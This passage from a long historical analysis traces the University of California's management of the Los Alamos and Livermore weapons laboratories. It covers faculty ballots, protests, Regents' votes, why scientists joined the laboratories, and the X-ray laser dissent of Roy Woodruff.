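| 2004 | Should it compete to keep the weapons laboratories? | 3,271 respondents | 67% yes, 21% no, 13% no position |

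The 1970 vote to stay was a qualified endorsement. By the University of California Academic Senate's count, professors voted 2,278 to 1,712 against leaving, and 2,810 to 984 for the contract changes that Zinner's committee had proposed. Since only 984 people opposed the changes, at least a thousand of those who voted to stay must also have voted for the changes.

### How 64 percent became 28 percent

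In 1990 University of California faculty voted on whether the university should phase out its responsibility for Los Alamos and Livermore "in a timely and orderly manner". The Los Angeles Times reported that the proposition won on all nine campuses, including by 312 to 75 at Santa Barbara and 204 to 201 at Irvine. But according to the university's Academic Senate research policy committee, the chair of the Academic Council, who represented the faculty, told the Regents that the result was 28 percent for, 15 percent against and 57 percent "other".

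The two sets of figures have different denominators. Of the 4,791 people who voted, about 3,085 wanted to leave and 1,706 wanted to stay. The percentages given to the Regents imply an electorate of about 11,100, of whom some 6,300 did not vote. Dividing by the whole electorate gives:

- **For leaving:** 3,085 ÷ 11,100 = 28 percent
- **For staying:** 1,706 ÷ 11,100 = 15 percent
- **Not voting:** 6,300 ÷ 11,100 = 57 percent

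The arithmetic is right, but the label "other" is misleading because it looks like a third opinion. A Regent skimming the figures would have concluded that barely a quarter of the faculty wanted to leave, and might not have noticed that only about half as many had voted to stay.

President Gardner's aides also argued that opposition might be overstated, because only 42 percent of professors had voted. The research policy committee put turnout at 45 percent, one of the highest the faculty had ever recorded. The aides' caution is fair for any voluntary ballot, since people who want a change have more reason to vote. But the whole faculty would have been evenly divided only if the non-voters had favoured staying by about 61 to 39, nearly the reverse of the actual vote.

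Support in the 2004 poll would also look much weaker as a share of the whole electorate. The UC Academic Senate's *UC Faculty Senate Endorses Competition for National Labs* (2004) announced "overwhelming support" for a bid. The 67 percent of 3,271 respondents who favored one come to about 2,190 people, or 20 percent of an electorate the size of the one in 1990. About a third fewer people responded than had voted in 1990. Part of the shortfall may have been technical. The Senate ran the poll by email, and the UC San Diego Academic Senate's *Systemwide Survey on the DOE National Labs* (2004) warned the day before the poll closed that some of the messages had gone into spam folders.

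### Comparing the ballots

The four results are not directly comparable because the questions and circumstances changed. The 1996 ballot is the hardest to interpret. In 2004 the University of California Academic Senate described it as a vote on renewing the contract for all three laboratories, including the uncontroversial, unclassified one at Berkeley. That wording would have given a professor who disliked weapons work but valued the Berkeley laboratory a reason to vote yes. But in notices issued during the voting, the Senate described a proposition about only Los Alamos and Livermore, and by the end of May only four campuses had held mail ballots on it. The notices are more likely to be right about the wording. If the 61 percent comes from those ballots, it does not represent the whole faculty.

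Santa Barbara provides a cleaner comparison because its faculty voted twice on nearly the same proposition. In 1990, 81 percent of those voting wanted to phase out the contracts, but in April 1996 only 52 percent did, on a turnout of 35 percent. Berkeley's faculty voted 380 to 357 to keep the ties in spring 1985, for the phase-out in 1990, and against it in 1996. At Santa Cruz, where every campus result had gone against the laboratories six years earlier, the local Senate voted 30 to 16 in favour of university management, according to UC Santa Cruz Currents' *Negotiations start for nuclear labs* (1996).

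Faculty opinion moved a long way in both directions within about a decade. Before the 1990 vote, critics had accused Livermore officials of exaggerating progress on missile defence and of lobbying Congress against limits on nuclear testing. Between 1990 and 1996, the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States stopped testing, and the university signed contracts with more oversight and more money for joint research. We can't tell from the ballots how much each of these changes contributed to the shift. But much of it came before DOE put the contracts up for bids in 2003, so the competition cannot explain all of it.

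In 1990 a professor could vote for an orderly withdrawal without knowing who would run the laboratories next. By 2004 a law required DOE to hold a competition, so declining to bid would have meant handing the laboratories to a rival university or a company. The Senate polled its members from 3 to 14 May, after town hall meetings on several campuses and the publication of eleven short background papers. Supporters of a bid most often cited collaboration with faculty and students and the quality of the laboratories' unclassified research, which was nearly half of their total research. Among opponents, 80 percent said that the laboratories' mission was essentially different from the university's, and half thought that the recent scandals had hurt the university's image, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC poll shows faculty favor lab bids* (2004).

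Los Alamos had begun to manufacture some plutonium pits, the cores that trigger nuclear warheads, but only 25 percent of the same respondents agreed that making weapons components was an appropriate activity for the university to manage. The Daily Bruin reported that 75 percent thought it inappropriate. This goes beyond what the Senate had announced, since those who did not agree may have included people with no view. Even so, many who wanted the university to bid must have declined to endorse part of the work involved. George Blumenthal, the Senate's vice-chair, called component manufacturing "a bitter pill to swallow" even for supporters of the laboratories.

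### Students, peace groups and physicists

Students opposed the contracts more steadily than the faculty did. The laboratories drew criticism during the protests against the Vietnam War. The University of California Student Association took a position against them in about 1972 and voted overwhelmingly in September 1987 to maintain it. *This Date in UCSF History* (1987), an article in the San Francisco campus's student newspaper, Synapse, argued that students needed to agree only that secret research did not belong in an institution devoted to open discussion, not on whether nuclear weapons research was wise. Jendresen's committee came to the same conclusion about secret research two years later.

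Organisers from established peace groups founded the UC Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project in 1976, and this Berkeley campaign helped to push President Saxon into appointing Gerberding's committee. They wanted the laboratories converted, a public review of the university's contracts, and a study by outsiders of the danger from plutonium at the sites. That October more than a hundred people signed their letter asking the Regents to let the public take part in the review. In the spring of 1979 they brought 4,000 people to a rally at Livermore in a rainstorm. Six members also staged a sit-in at Saxon's office, and a jury acquitted them of trespass after a week of testimony, including two hours from Saxon.

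In Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* (1981), members of the group said they had soon given up on the university as a force for reform and added a demand that it cut its ties with the laboratories. They said the university gave the arms race a "mantle of legitimacy". The protesters agreed with the university's defenders that its name made people trust the laboratories, and objected to the arrangement for that reason. Nobody could test whether weapons programmes would have found less support in Washington without the university's name, because the university never cut its ties. By 1981 the group admitted that it had achieved none of its stated goals. Several of its most active members had left to look after babies or had grown tired of the issue.

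The Livermore Action Group organised mass non-violent demonstrations at the laboratory from 1981 to 1984 (Hardman 2016, *UC Berkeley*). Opposition among professors became better organised in 1986, when twelve of them formed an ad hoc group to inform their colleagues about the university's oversight of the laboratories (*Ad Hoc Group on the University of California and the Weapons Laboratories*, Online Archive of California).

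In 1987, the physicists Walter Kohn and Jose Fulco of Santa Barbara wrote to Gardner with 48 colleagues, including two Nobel laureates, after a newspaper article suggested that the laboratories had helped to turn the Reagan administration against a complete ban on nuclear tests. They were disturbed by reports that the laboratories had designed warheads in a way that made a test ban impractical. In a separate appeal, 200 Berkeley professors called this a failure of the university's oversight.

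The university's advisory committee on the laboratories investigated and cleared them. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2017), which reprints a report from the time, says the committee found that the warheads were robust, that their designers had tried to minimise the need for testing, and that the laboratories' advocacy of new programmes had been proper. The committee also said that setting the laboratories' goals would exceed the university's authority. Kohn and Fulco replied with a long analysis of evidence from Congress, scholars and the press, and complained that the committee had made no independent technical judgement of the laboratories' position on testing. If they were right, the committee had relied largely on the laboratories' own advice to decide whether that advice was honest.

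Public protest continued on a smaller scale after the Cold War. In 1992, activists from New Mexico told the Regents that Los Alamos was damaging their health and environment. From about 2002, the Coalition to Demilitarize the University of California, a student group, held teach-ins and urged alumni to stop donating. On 9 May 2007, while the federal government was considering Livermore's design for a new warhead, more than 40 people on four campuses began a hunger strike. They demanded that the Regents use their 17 May meeting to debate a resolution to cut ties with the laboratories.

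The Regents declined, and police arrested 13 students who held a sit-in at the meeting, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *University of California students campaign against nuclear weapons, 2007*. The Santa Barbara Independent's *UCSB Students Arrested at UC Regents Meeting* (2007) reported that three of those arrested were from Santa Barbara, where the hunger strikers had lived in tents outside an administrative building. Several Regents then went outside and offered to meet the strike's leaders. The coalition disbanded in 2010 without getting the debate it wanted.

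### Governor Brown and the Regents

Governor Jerry Brown had more formal power than any other opponent because he sat on the board. Soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, he moved that the Regents end the weapons contracts. They voted the motion down, and he lost again the following year, as College Press Service's *U. California Votes To Continue Nuclear Arms Work* reported. Brown called the university "basically a cover and an insulating mechanism" that let the laboratories do much as they liked. He told the other Regents that they were competent to handle parking tickets and housing, but not something this serious. They voted 15 to 5 to continue the contracts, although he had appointed many of them.

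Brown then asked for stricter oversight and an attempt to evaluate the social effects of the laboratories' work. According to the Conversion Project, Saxon and a majority of the board weakened the plan. The group praised Brown's consistency but thought him weak and opportunistic, and pointed out that he could have changed the majority through his appointments.

No later vote for which a count survives came as close as the one in 1980:

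| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Continue the contracts | 15 to 5 |
| September 1987 | Renew for five years | 17 to 3, one abstention |
| September 1990 | Negotiate new contracts | 13 to 3 |
| November 1992 | Approve the new contracts | 16 to 1 |
| June 1996 | Open negotiations on an extension | Unanimous |

Kiernan, in *UC Looks for Payoffs from Weapons Labs*, reports the 17 to 3 vote and a five-year fee of $62.5 million. The fee matches the $12.5 million a year in the September 1987 contracts, not the 1992 contracts, when the vote was 16 to 1. The vote count for September 1990 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Near on UC Operation of Nuclear Labs* (1991), and the unanimous vote comes from UC Santa Cruz's *A University of California campus-wide debate* (1996).

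The Regents' votes did not follow faculty opinion. Three Regents opposed the contracts in 1987 and three in 1990, a few months after the faculty had voted nearly two to one to end the university's management of the laboratories. Dissent was highest in 1980, when the faculty was on record as wanting the university to stay but the governor wanted it to leave. The only opponent in 1992 was Lieutenant Governor Leo McCarthy, who wanted a commitment to more civilian research and suggested waiting to learn what the incoming Clinton administration wanted.

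The timing of the contracts also hurt the protesters. The university had to give DOE two years' notice before leaving, so the Regents effectively decided whether to renew when they agreed to negotiate. They agreed in September 1985, after a debate that, in the Academic Senate's view, had aroused little interest on any campus. The physicists' letters and the student resolution came in 1987, when renewal was almost inevitable.

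### What the university conceded

The university responded to its critics mainly with advisory bodies and money. It set up the scientific advisory committee after the 1970 ballot and the President's Council on the National Laboratories with the 1992 contracts, which also promised more academic freedom. By 1996, however, the council had only one appointed faculty representative, besides the chair and vice-chair of the Academic Council, who served ex officio.

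The 1992 contracts raised the fee from $13 million a year to about $30 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Renews Pacts With Energy, Weapons Labs*, and part of it paid for research with the campuses. Gardner had defended the contracts as a public service. Jack Peltason, who had succeeded him as president, recommended them by saying that what had been a civic responsibility was now "a great opportunity for major benefit to the university".

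The university also paid for peace research through the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Gold's committee, citing a 1995 review of the institute, claimed that this money was part of a bargain with the faculty. The committee thought the institute might be the only university body that depended directly on the laboratory contract. DOE could have kept funding the institute without the contract if it valued the work, but critics of the laboratories who wanted the institute to survive had a reason to hesitate before voting to give up the contract.

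Research collaboration may have had a similar effect on a larger scale. In 1995 Los Alamos reported joint publications with 333 members of the university's faculty, and Livermore reported "interactions" with 223. Collaboration was among the main reasons supporters of a bid gave in 2004. This is consistent with the money having changed minds, but does not prove that it did. Jendresen's committee doubted that access depended on the contract, and its doubt is supported by the fact that Los Alamos also published with 1,215 professors from other universities.

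In 1996 the faculty won a delay in the Regents' vote. The Academic Council asked the new president, Richard Atkinson, to postpone it until June so that campuses could finish their ballots, and the Regents voted that month. The University of California Academic Senate reported before the vote that all observers thought nothing the faculty said was likely to change the outcome.

None of these concessions reduced weapons work or gave the faculty a veto over the contracts. The faculty was more supportive in 2004, and the Academic Council tried to attach terms to that support. The *Academic Council's Statement of Principles On Competing for the NNSA Laboratories* (Blumenthal, 2004) said that the university should offer to manage the laboratories only as a public service, without gain or loss, and only if it could manage them more effectively than anyone else. It also said that the university must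 be the dominant partner, with the right to hire and fire key managers. The faculty voted for a bid, but the university did not meet these main conditions when it entered a for-profit partnership the following year and shared control with Bechtel.

### The manufacturing resolution and after

The next dispute was over plutonium pits. In March 1990 the university president's office had written to a correspondent that it had "no intention of managing a production facility" and that its contract was for research only. The letter appears in *University of California Academic Senate and other resolutions & articles*, a collection by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament group. But the contract that LANS signed for Los Alamos let the government order as many pits as it judged necessary.

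On 30 January 2008 the Academic Senate's assembly voted overwhelmingly for a resolution expressing grave concern about this. It recommended that the university re-examine its involvement in Los Alamos if pit production rose above the current level, or if the university could not find out how many pits the laboratory was making. The second condition recognized that the university might not know the output of a laboratory it operated. Members had also learned that the contract could bind the university for much longer than the seven years advertised to bidders.

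The Senate's chair, Michael Brown, said that the government had not fully disclosed its production plans during the contract negotiations, and that the faculty therefore did not know about them when it answered the 2004 survey (UC Academic Senate, *Assembly Endorses “Pits” Resolution*, 2008). His account weakens the survey as evidence of consent. Three-quarters of respondents had already declined to endorse making components, and they had in mind a smaller operation than the contract allowed. But the Assembly's resolution only advised the university's president, and it asked for a review rather than withdrawal.

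Socialist Viewpoint reported that the Regents took up the question at a meeting in November 2017, when NNSA put Los Alamos out to bid again. The university returned as a member of Triad. Critics objected again, and an article in the East Bay Express in February 2018 called the university "The University of Nuclear Bombs". In September 2024 Synapse reprinted the 1987 student article that called for a break with the laboratories, though it ran in a column on the history of the San Francisco campus.

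Opponents now have fewer occasions to organise around. Under the old five-year contracts, the Regents regularly had to decide whether to keep managing the laboratories, and faculty ballots, student resolutions and rallies clustered around those decisions. The current contracts run longer, and as of 2026 the next fixed date is October 2028, when the Los Alamos contract expires.

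## What laboratory scientists said about working for a university

Laboratory staff who spoke about the University of California usually said they liked working for it, and people involved in hiring said its name helped them recruit. This is good evidence that scientists valued the university, but weaker evidence that it attracted people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Staff also valued the equipment, pay, pensions and colleagues, and no published survey appears to rank these reasons for joining.

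### The staff who asked for a meeting

The University of California Academic Senate reported in 1989 that every employee who asked to meet Malcolm Jendresen's faculty committee favoured university operation. These employees praised the campus-like setting, the benefits and the high ethical standards in research, and felt they had academic freedom within the limits of the laboratories' mission.

The employees chose to meet the committee, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be from a random sample. Those who feared losing a university pension had more reason to request a meeting than those who were indifferent to the university. If the committee had instead drawn 30 names from the payroll and all 30 had favoured the university, it could have been about 95 percent confident that fewer than one employee in ten disagreed. The employees were also talking to professors from the institution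 that employed them. And the committee could not hear from scientists who had turned down a job at the laboratories, whose reasons would have been better evidence about recruitment.

The staff credited the university with keeping DOE at a distance, but they were comparing their laboratories with government-run ones, which they thought bureaucracy had largely paralysed. That is an argument for having some contractor between scientists and DOE, and a company could also fill that role. AT&T was then running Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The committee's outside experts knew several laboratories and could compare operators more widely. They thought some alternatives would damage the laboratories' programmes, but several said the laboratories' performance did not depend critically on the university.

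Staff surveys at Los Alamos in 1992, 1994 and 1995 showed a lack of confidence in senior management. Warren Gold's committee cited them in its 1996 report for the University of California Academic Senate. The committee also recorded allegations that managers routinely threatened staff with the loss of their jobs, and complained that the university president's office was apparently not interested in investigating. It summarised the surveys in one sentence, without figures, so it is hard to judge how widespread the discontent was or whether Los Alamos was worse than other large employers.

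Staff could distrust their managers and still be glad to work for the university. They praised its reputation, its benefits and the distance it kept between them and DOE, all of which it could provide without taking much part in running the laboratories. Their complaints were about the managers it had chosen to do that job. A scientist considering an offer can see the employer's name and pension plan but usually learns what the managers are like only after starting work, so poor management was more likely to make people leave than to stop them from joining.

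### Gusterson's fieldwork

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent more time with the scientists than any committee did, and he had no part in the contract. He had been a peace activist, and became interested in weapons scientists after he debated one from Livermore and found he liked his opponent. He spent two and a half years studying the laboratory for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996), according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

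Gusterson moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student. He told Guernica that he had lived with laboratory staff in three houses, gone to church, and joined the laboratory's singles group and sports teams. In a later talk, he said that one contact had led to dozens of interviewees. This method has its own selection problem, since people tend to introduce a researcher to friends who think as they do. But his subjects were not trying to influence a decision about their employer, and he could compare what they told him with how they lived.

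The scientists told him about the technical challenge, their clever colleagues and the "ultimate toy shop" of equipment. They also liked being free of the bureaucracy they associated with universities and companies. This is hard to reconcile with the praise Jendresen's committee heard for a campus-like atmosphere. Perhaps the scientists wanted the intellectual life of a campus without its administration. If so, they liked the laboratory partly because it was not really a university.

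Others gave more ordinary reasons. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. King had the impression that most employees had joined, as he had, because they needed work and were offered a job at good pay. Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist who had been at Livermore since 1957, had become a public critic of the weapons programme and had little reason to flatter it. But his September 1989 article *At Peace With the Bomb* called the laboratories' jobs some of the best open to American scientists. It listed high pay, job security, benefits, facilities, travel to scientific meetings and generous retirement programmes. DeWitt did not include the university itself in this list, although some of these advantages came through it.

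Gusterson later gave the university's name much more weight. In December 2007, soon after Livermore changed operators, he told a newspaper that almost everyone he had interviewed at either laboratory said it was very important to them to say they worked for the University of California, "not just a bomb factory". The UCSD Guardian, the student newspaper at San Diego, repeated the remark in 2008.

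This is the best evidence that the name mattered to scientists, because it comes from many private conversations over two decades. But Gusterson was describing how people liked to present their employer rather than why they took the job. A physicist might join for the equipment and the salary, and then enjoy mentioning the university at a party. Gusterson also argued in *Nuclear Rites* that the laboratory reshapes its recruits' beliefs, vocabulary and even their fears as it turns them into weapons scientists. If so, some of them may have learned to value the university's name after they arrived, and what they told him about it would be a poor guide to what had attracted them.

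The university's name probably mattered most to people whose friends and neighbours disapproved of their work. The book's publisher, the University of California Press, says that many of the scientists were Christians convinced that the work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. MIT News adds that some of the Christians suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. A university would have been easier to defend in those circles than an arms company. If so, the university helped with recruitment partly by making the work look respectable, as the protesters had accused it of doing.

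### Testimony from people who had hired scientists

Herbert York, Livermore's first director and the first chancellor of the university's San Diego campus, told The UCSD Guardian in 2008 that new young scientists generally regarded the University of California as "a great place to work for". He said that most laboratory staff disliked the new partnership with Bechtel because of how it affected their pensions, health care and sense of intellectual freedom, and that people had more confidence in the university than in Bechtel.

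York's testimony carries extra weight because he did not want the university to keep the laboratories. He thought weapons work lay outside the normal purposes of a university, and said that if he were king he would end the connection. But he had directed Livermore in the 1950s, so his view of what young scientists wanted half a century later was presumably second-hand. He also expected the change of management to make little difference eventually, which suggests he did not think the laboratories would fail to find staff without the university in sole charge.

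Most of the other testimony came from people defending the contract. In March 2003, while DOE was reviewing the university's role at Los Alamos, *The University and the Laboratory* in APS News presented comments from five prominent members of the two institutions. William Frazer, the university's former senior vice-president, wrote that staff had assured him that belonging to the university greatly helped them recruit. William Press, a deputy director of Los Alamos, said that its roughly 200 group leaders, who ran the technical teams, reported that university management affected their hiring. Siegfried Hecker, a former director, said the university's prestige attracted the best people.

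The group leaders are the most useful witnesses, because they made job offers and would have heard why candidates accepted or refused. However, we know their views through a senior manager who was arguing that a change of operator would wreck the laboratory. Jill Trewhella, who led the bioscience division, also thought that the university attracted scientists. But she wrote that she herself had come to Los Alamos because she was inspired by the prospect of using technologies from weapons physics in molecular biophysics.

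Early recruits often came through personal connections, which makes the effect of the university's name hard to isolate. A physicist finishing a doctorate at Harvard in the mid-1950s recalled in Inference that an assistant professor had heard about a new laboratory opening at "the University of California at Berkeley". The laboratory was Livermore. The professor passed the student's details to Edward Teller, and the student and Teller arranged to meet at a physics conference. The student heard the university's name first, but also had a teacher's recommendation and a meeting with one of the country's best-known physicists.

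### Which attractions needed a university

The university controlled only some of the things that scientists said they valued.

| Attraction | Who controlled it | Did it require a university operator? |
|---|---|---|
| The university's name | The university | Yes |
| Pension and other benefits | The university, under its contract with DOE | No, but staff would lose the university's own plan if it left |
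| Job security | Laboratory managers, within federal budgets | No |
| Basic research | Laboratory directors and DOE | No, though a university might defend it harder |
| Unique machines | The federal government | No |
| Pay | The university, with DOE's approval | No |
| Mission | The federal government | No |
| Location | The federal government | No |

The laboratories' mission mattered a great deal to weapons scientists. The University of California was the sole operator throughout the 1990s, but the laboratories found it harder to recruit and keep these scientists after the Cold War ended and nuclear testing stopped in 1992. In June 1997 Kent Johnson, chief of staff of Livermore's weapons division, described a "crisis of confidence". The Christian Science Monitor's *Ending Brain Drain at US Bomb Labs* attributed the departures to budget cuts and a lost sense of purpose. *TRUTH is Generated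 HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, describes a senior engineer who struggled to attract new staff with the promise of challenging work because the laboratory's mission was foundering. In a 2003 interview that Foreign Policy In Focus later quoted, Bruce Goodwin, head of Livermore's weapons programme, said that attracting the right people had become harder over the previous ten years.

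The laboratories carried the university's name throughout those years, so the name cannot explain why recruiting became harder. It may still have helped, since recruiting might have been even harder under another operator. But it did not make up for a mission that young physicists thought was finished.

The government responded by giving weapons scientists new problems and new machines. Its programme for maintaining warheads without testing paid for the world's most powerful laser at Livermore, an X-ray facility for studying implosions at Los Alamos, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Gusterson wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that these facilities had helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. The programme also paid for a large pulsed-power machine at Sandia, a laboratory run by a company.

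DeWitt said he had spent most of his first 18 years at Livermore on basic research, the kind of physics that professors publish. This work probably made a career at a weapons laboratory tolerable for many scientists. The university encouraged directors to protect it, although DOE paid for it. Hecker recalled that in his first month as director, in 1986, the chair of the university's advisory committee made clear that he had to uphold the laboratory's tradition of world-class science. Another operator could give a director the same instruction, and Oak Ridge had close research ties with the University of Tennessee while a company ran the laboratory. But a university has more reason to mean it, because its own reputation rests on research. Budgets set in Washington limited what any operator could protect.

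The pension probably did more to keep people than to attract them. Bradley McAlpine, an Air Force officer, interviewed staff at many levels of Los Alamos in 2014 and 2015, when the for-profit partnership LANS ran it. He reported in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Human and Intellectual Capital for Sustaining Nuclear Deterrence* (2015) that the change from a pension to a 401(k), a retirement savings account that employees can take with them when they leave, had significantly affected retention. The University of California was still a partner in LANS, so its involvement alone did not preserve the pension. A company could in principle offer an equally generous pension if the government agreed to pay for it.

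Pay and location mattered more to scientists as they advanced in their careers and started families. In one of the two weapons directorates that McAlpine compared, the most junior engineers earned about 10 percent more than the market average, while scientists in the top grade earned about 11 percent less. In the other, senior scientists earned roughly the market rate. McAlpine identified five to seven years of service as the critical time for keeping people, because the laboratory had already paid for their training and security clearances and many were starting families. Junior staff wanted affordable day care and better gyms, which were scarce in a small mountain town. They also disliked the bureaucracy that came with DOE's oversight.

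### What recruitment and exit data show

More recent evidence covers the whole weapons complex and does not report separately on the university's laboratories. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) drew on interviews with the six contractors that ran seven of the government's nuclear weapons sites. Two of them, Triad and LLNS, include the University of California, and companies ran the other sites. Between 2018 and 2022, candidates accepted 80 to 93 percent of the contractors' job offers. The contractors said that those who declined cited pay and benefits, location, or the time hiring took. All six said they had difficulty offering competitive pay and benefits, and one said private firms could offer bonuses and stock options.

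GAO did not say which acceptance rates belonged to which sites, so readers cannot use them to test whether the university's partnerships did better. It also asked contractors about their difficulties, not about what attracted people, so they would not have mentioned a good reputation. The report does show limits on an operator's freedom to compete for staff. Contractors needed NNSA's approval for many changes to pay and benefits, and one said a decision could take three to six months, a delay that a university operator would also face.

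Company operators also recruited successfully on campuses. In 2005 Sandia, then run by Lockheed Martin, was recruiting at 22 selected colleges and universities and offering 1,200 student internships, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear security agency needs more scientists, GAO says* (2005). GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) found the weapons contractors' recruiting methods generally effective and similar to those of six organisations with comparable workforces. The report also listed a possible change of contractor among the uncertainties that could make hiring harder. Some of the staff's attachment to the university may therefore have been a wish to avoid disruption, which people at any long-standing employer might share.

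Hiring at Los Alamos peaked at 2,500 people in 2023, when the government was expanding weapons work. Its director, Thom Mason, expected hiring to fall back to about 800 a year, AIP reported, and the laboratory directors named housing shortages and the cost of living among their continuing problems. James Peery, the director of Sandia, said at the time that people were still leaving disproportionately between three and seven years after joining, according to Exchange Monitor. McAlpine had found a similar pattern at Los Alamos, so having a university among the operators does not seem to prevent it.

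The contractors run exit surveys, which could show how often people leave over pay, management or family reasons. But GAO found that NNSA did not collect the results, and recommended that it reassess what information it needed. NNSA agreed. Even complete exit surveys would leave out the people who matter most to the case for university management, who would have taken a weapons job from a university but never applied to a company.

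## What happened to scientists who dissented

The University of California gave its weapons scientists some protection when they contradicted the government, but much less when they contradicted their own laboratory. The faculty committees had found that scientists rarely had problems publishing unclassified work. Scientists got into trouble when they challenged what the laboratories were telling the government about weapons, or questioned whether the country should have the weapons at all.

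### Contradicting the government

One of the best stories in the university's favour concerns Roy Woodruff, later its best-known dissenter, who ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore in the 1980s. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but Livermore's experts thought the tests were broadly consistent with the limit. After Woodruff gave his views to the Washington Post, the Secretary of Energy woke him with a phone call at 5.30 a.m. to ask how he dared oppose the administration. Woodruff answered that he worked for the University of California and had every right to speak his mind, and by his account the Secretary apologised.

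Paul Brown, who led Livermore's arms control office, told this story in 1989 in the American Physical Society's newsletter *Physics and Society*, which printed papers from a debate about the university and the laboratories. He also quoted a letter from Charles Townes, a Berkeley physicist and Nobel laureate who led a commission on where to base the MX missile. Livermore was designing the missile's warhead, but its analysts had concluded that every proposed basing scheme was flawed. Townes wrote that most industrial organisations had been cautious about contradicting the Pentagon. He thought Livermore's staff spoke plainly in part because they were "protected by the management structure". Townes belonged to the university himself, but unlike most other witnesses, he had dealt with both kinds of organisation on the same question.

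In these cases the scientists criticised a treaty accusation and a basing plan, neither of which was Livermore's own work. In 1987 the laboratory also told Congress that a missile defence made of orbiting rockets would need ten times as many rockets against a modernised Soviet force. Livermore was developing a laser for the same programme, so doubts about the rockets did it little harm, unlike doubts about the laser.

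### The X-ray laser

The laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. It would have turned the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays. Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore and formally retired in 1975, and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted the laser to senior officials in Washington. Woodruff, who was responsible for the programme, thought their claims were "overly optimistic" and "technically incorrect".

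In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Woodruff drafted corrections to Keyworth and Nitze. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, did not want them sent, and Woodruff did not send them. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared Teller's claims with Woodruff's drafts and with what the laboratory's managers had been telling the government:

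| What Teller wrote | What Woodruff wanted to write | What managers told the government |
|---|---|---|
| Three test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions (1983) | "Solid qualitative agreement", a looser match | Woodruff's own memorandum of January 1984 reported "excellent quantitative agreement" on two of the three |
| The laser was ready for engineering (1983) | It was not ready, and critical physics experiments remained | The same memorandum said more experiments had to come before anyone could judge its feasibility as a weapon |
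| The first design would reach its intended brightness in the foreseeable future (1984) | Not this century at current funding, but possible with about $150 million a year | Similar forecasts from 1982 to 1984, which assumed support that never came |
| One desk-sized module of a later design could potentially destroy all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles (1984) | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | GAO did not check |

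Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread him. Batzel did not object to Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze, but thought a laboratory manager should not raise budgets with an arms negotiator. He preferred Woodruff to make the point in person. Woodruff met Keyworth briefly and Nitze for about two hours, but left Nitze nothing in writing. He never made his case to McFarlane, or to CIA director William Casey, whom Wood briefed in April 1985.

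As a result, Teller's claims were in writing, while Woodruff's direct replies were mostly oral. George Dacey, one of two investigators DOE appointed, decided that Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views more fully. Neither investigator was much of an outsider. Dacey was a president of Sandia, and the other, John Foster, had helped found Livermore and later directed it.

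The university's spokesman told reporters that, in Batzel's view, Woodruff could say what he wanted as a scientist, but only Batzel could speak for the laboratory. When asked whether Teller and Wood had been speaking for the laboratory, the spokesman said he did not know and added, "I have no access to Teller and Wood." DOE's investigators concluded that the two men had spoken as individuals. By that reasoning, the rule protected the speech of Teller, a retired founder who could write to the White House as he pleased, while Woodruff, the manager in charge of the laser, needed his director's consent to correct him.

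Woodruff was not clearly right on every point. GAO found that he and his colleagues had made claims similar to most of those he objected to, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether those claims were accurate. But GAO used the official statements as its standard of comparison and did not try to establish whether they were true. It could therefore show that optimism was common at Livermore, but not that it was justified. Livermore's leaders came to agree with Woodruff about the boldest claims. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the idea that one module could destroy the Soviet missile force. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

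### What the university did for Woodruff

Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985, saying he had "no other ethical choice". In April 1987 he filed a grievance with David Gardner, the university's president. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he complained that Batzel had downgraded him to analyst, an entry-level position, and ordered that he get no assignments that would make him visible.

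Deborah Blum, who covered the case for the Sacramento Bee, told the American Physical Society symposium that Gardner refused to meet Woodruff. William Frazer, the senior vice-president, met Woodruff before the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where talks between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed over missile defence. Woodruff warned him that the White House was getting biased information about the programme. Frazer acknowledged that he had done nothing to pass the warning on.

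Gardner asked his liaison James Kane, a former laboratory employee, to look into the dispute. Kane called it "a valid difference of opinion". Meanwhile, an official in the university's employee relations office wrote a memo suggesting that Woodruff be advised to "perfect" his complaint, which would make it so cumbersome that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The official also recommended that Gardner call for a review, because that would sell well.

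The dispute became public in October 1987, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed the missile shield released the grievance letter and the memo. The group's co-chair said both had arrived by post from an unknown sender. Woodruff confirmed that they were genuine but called the release "totally inappropriate". Brown later argued that the university's management had made it possible to bring the dispute into the open. The physicist Jose Fulco pointed out that neither the university nor the laboratory had done so, though Brown may still have been right that the case would have stayed hidden elsewhere in the defence world. Although Brown defended the university, he thought it should have investigated when Woodruff resigned.

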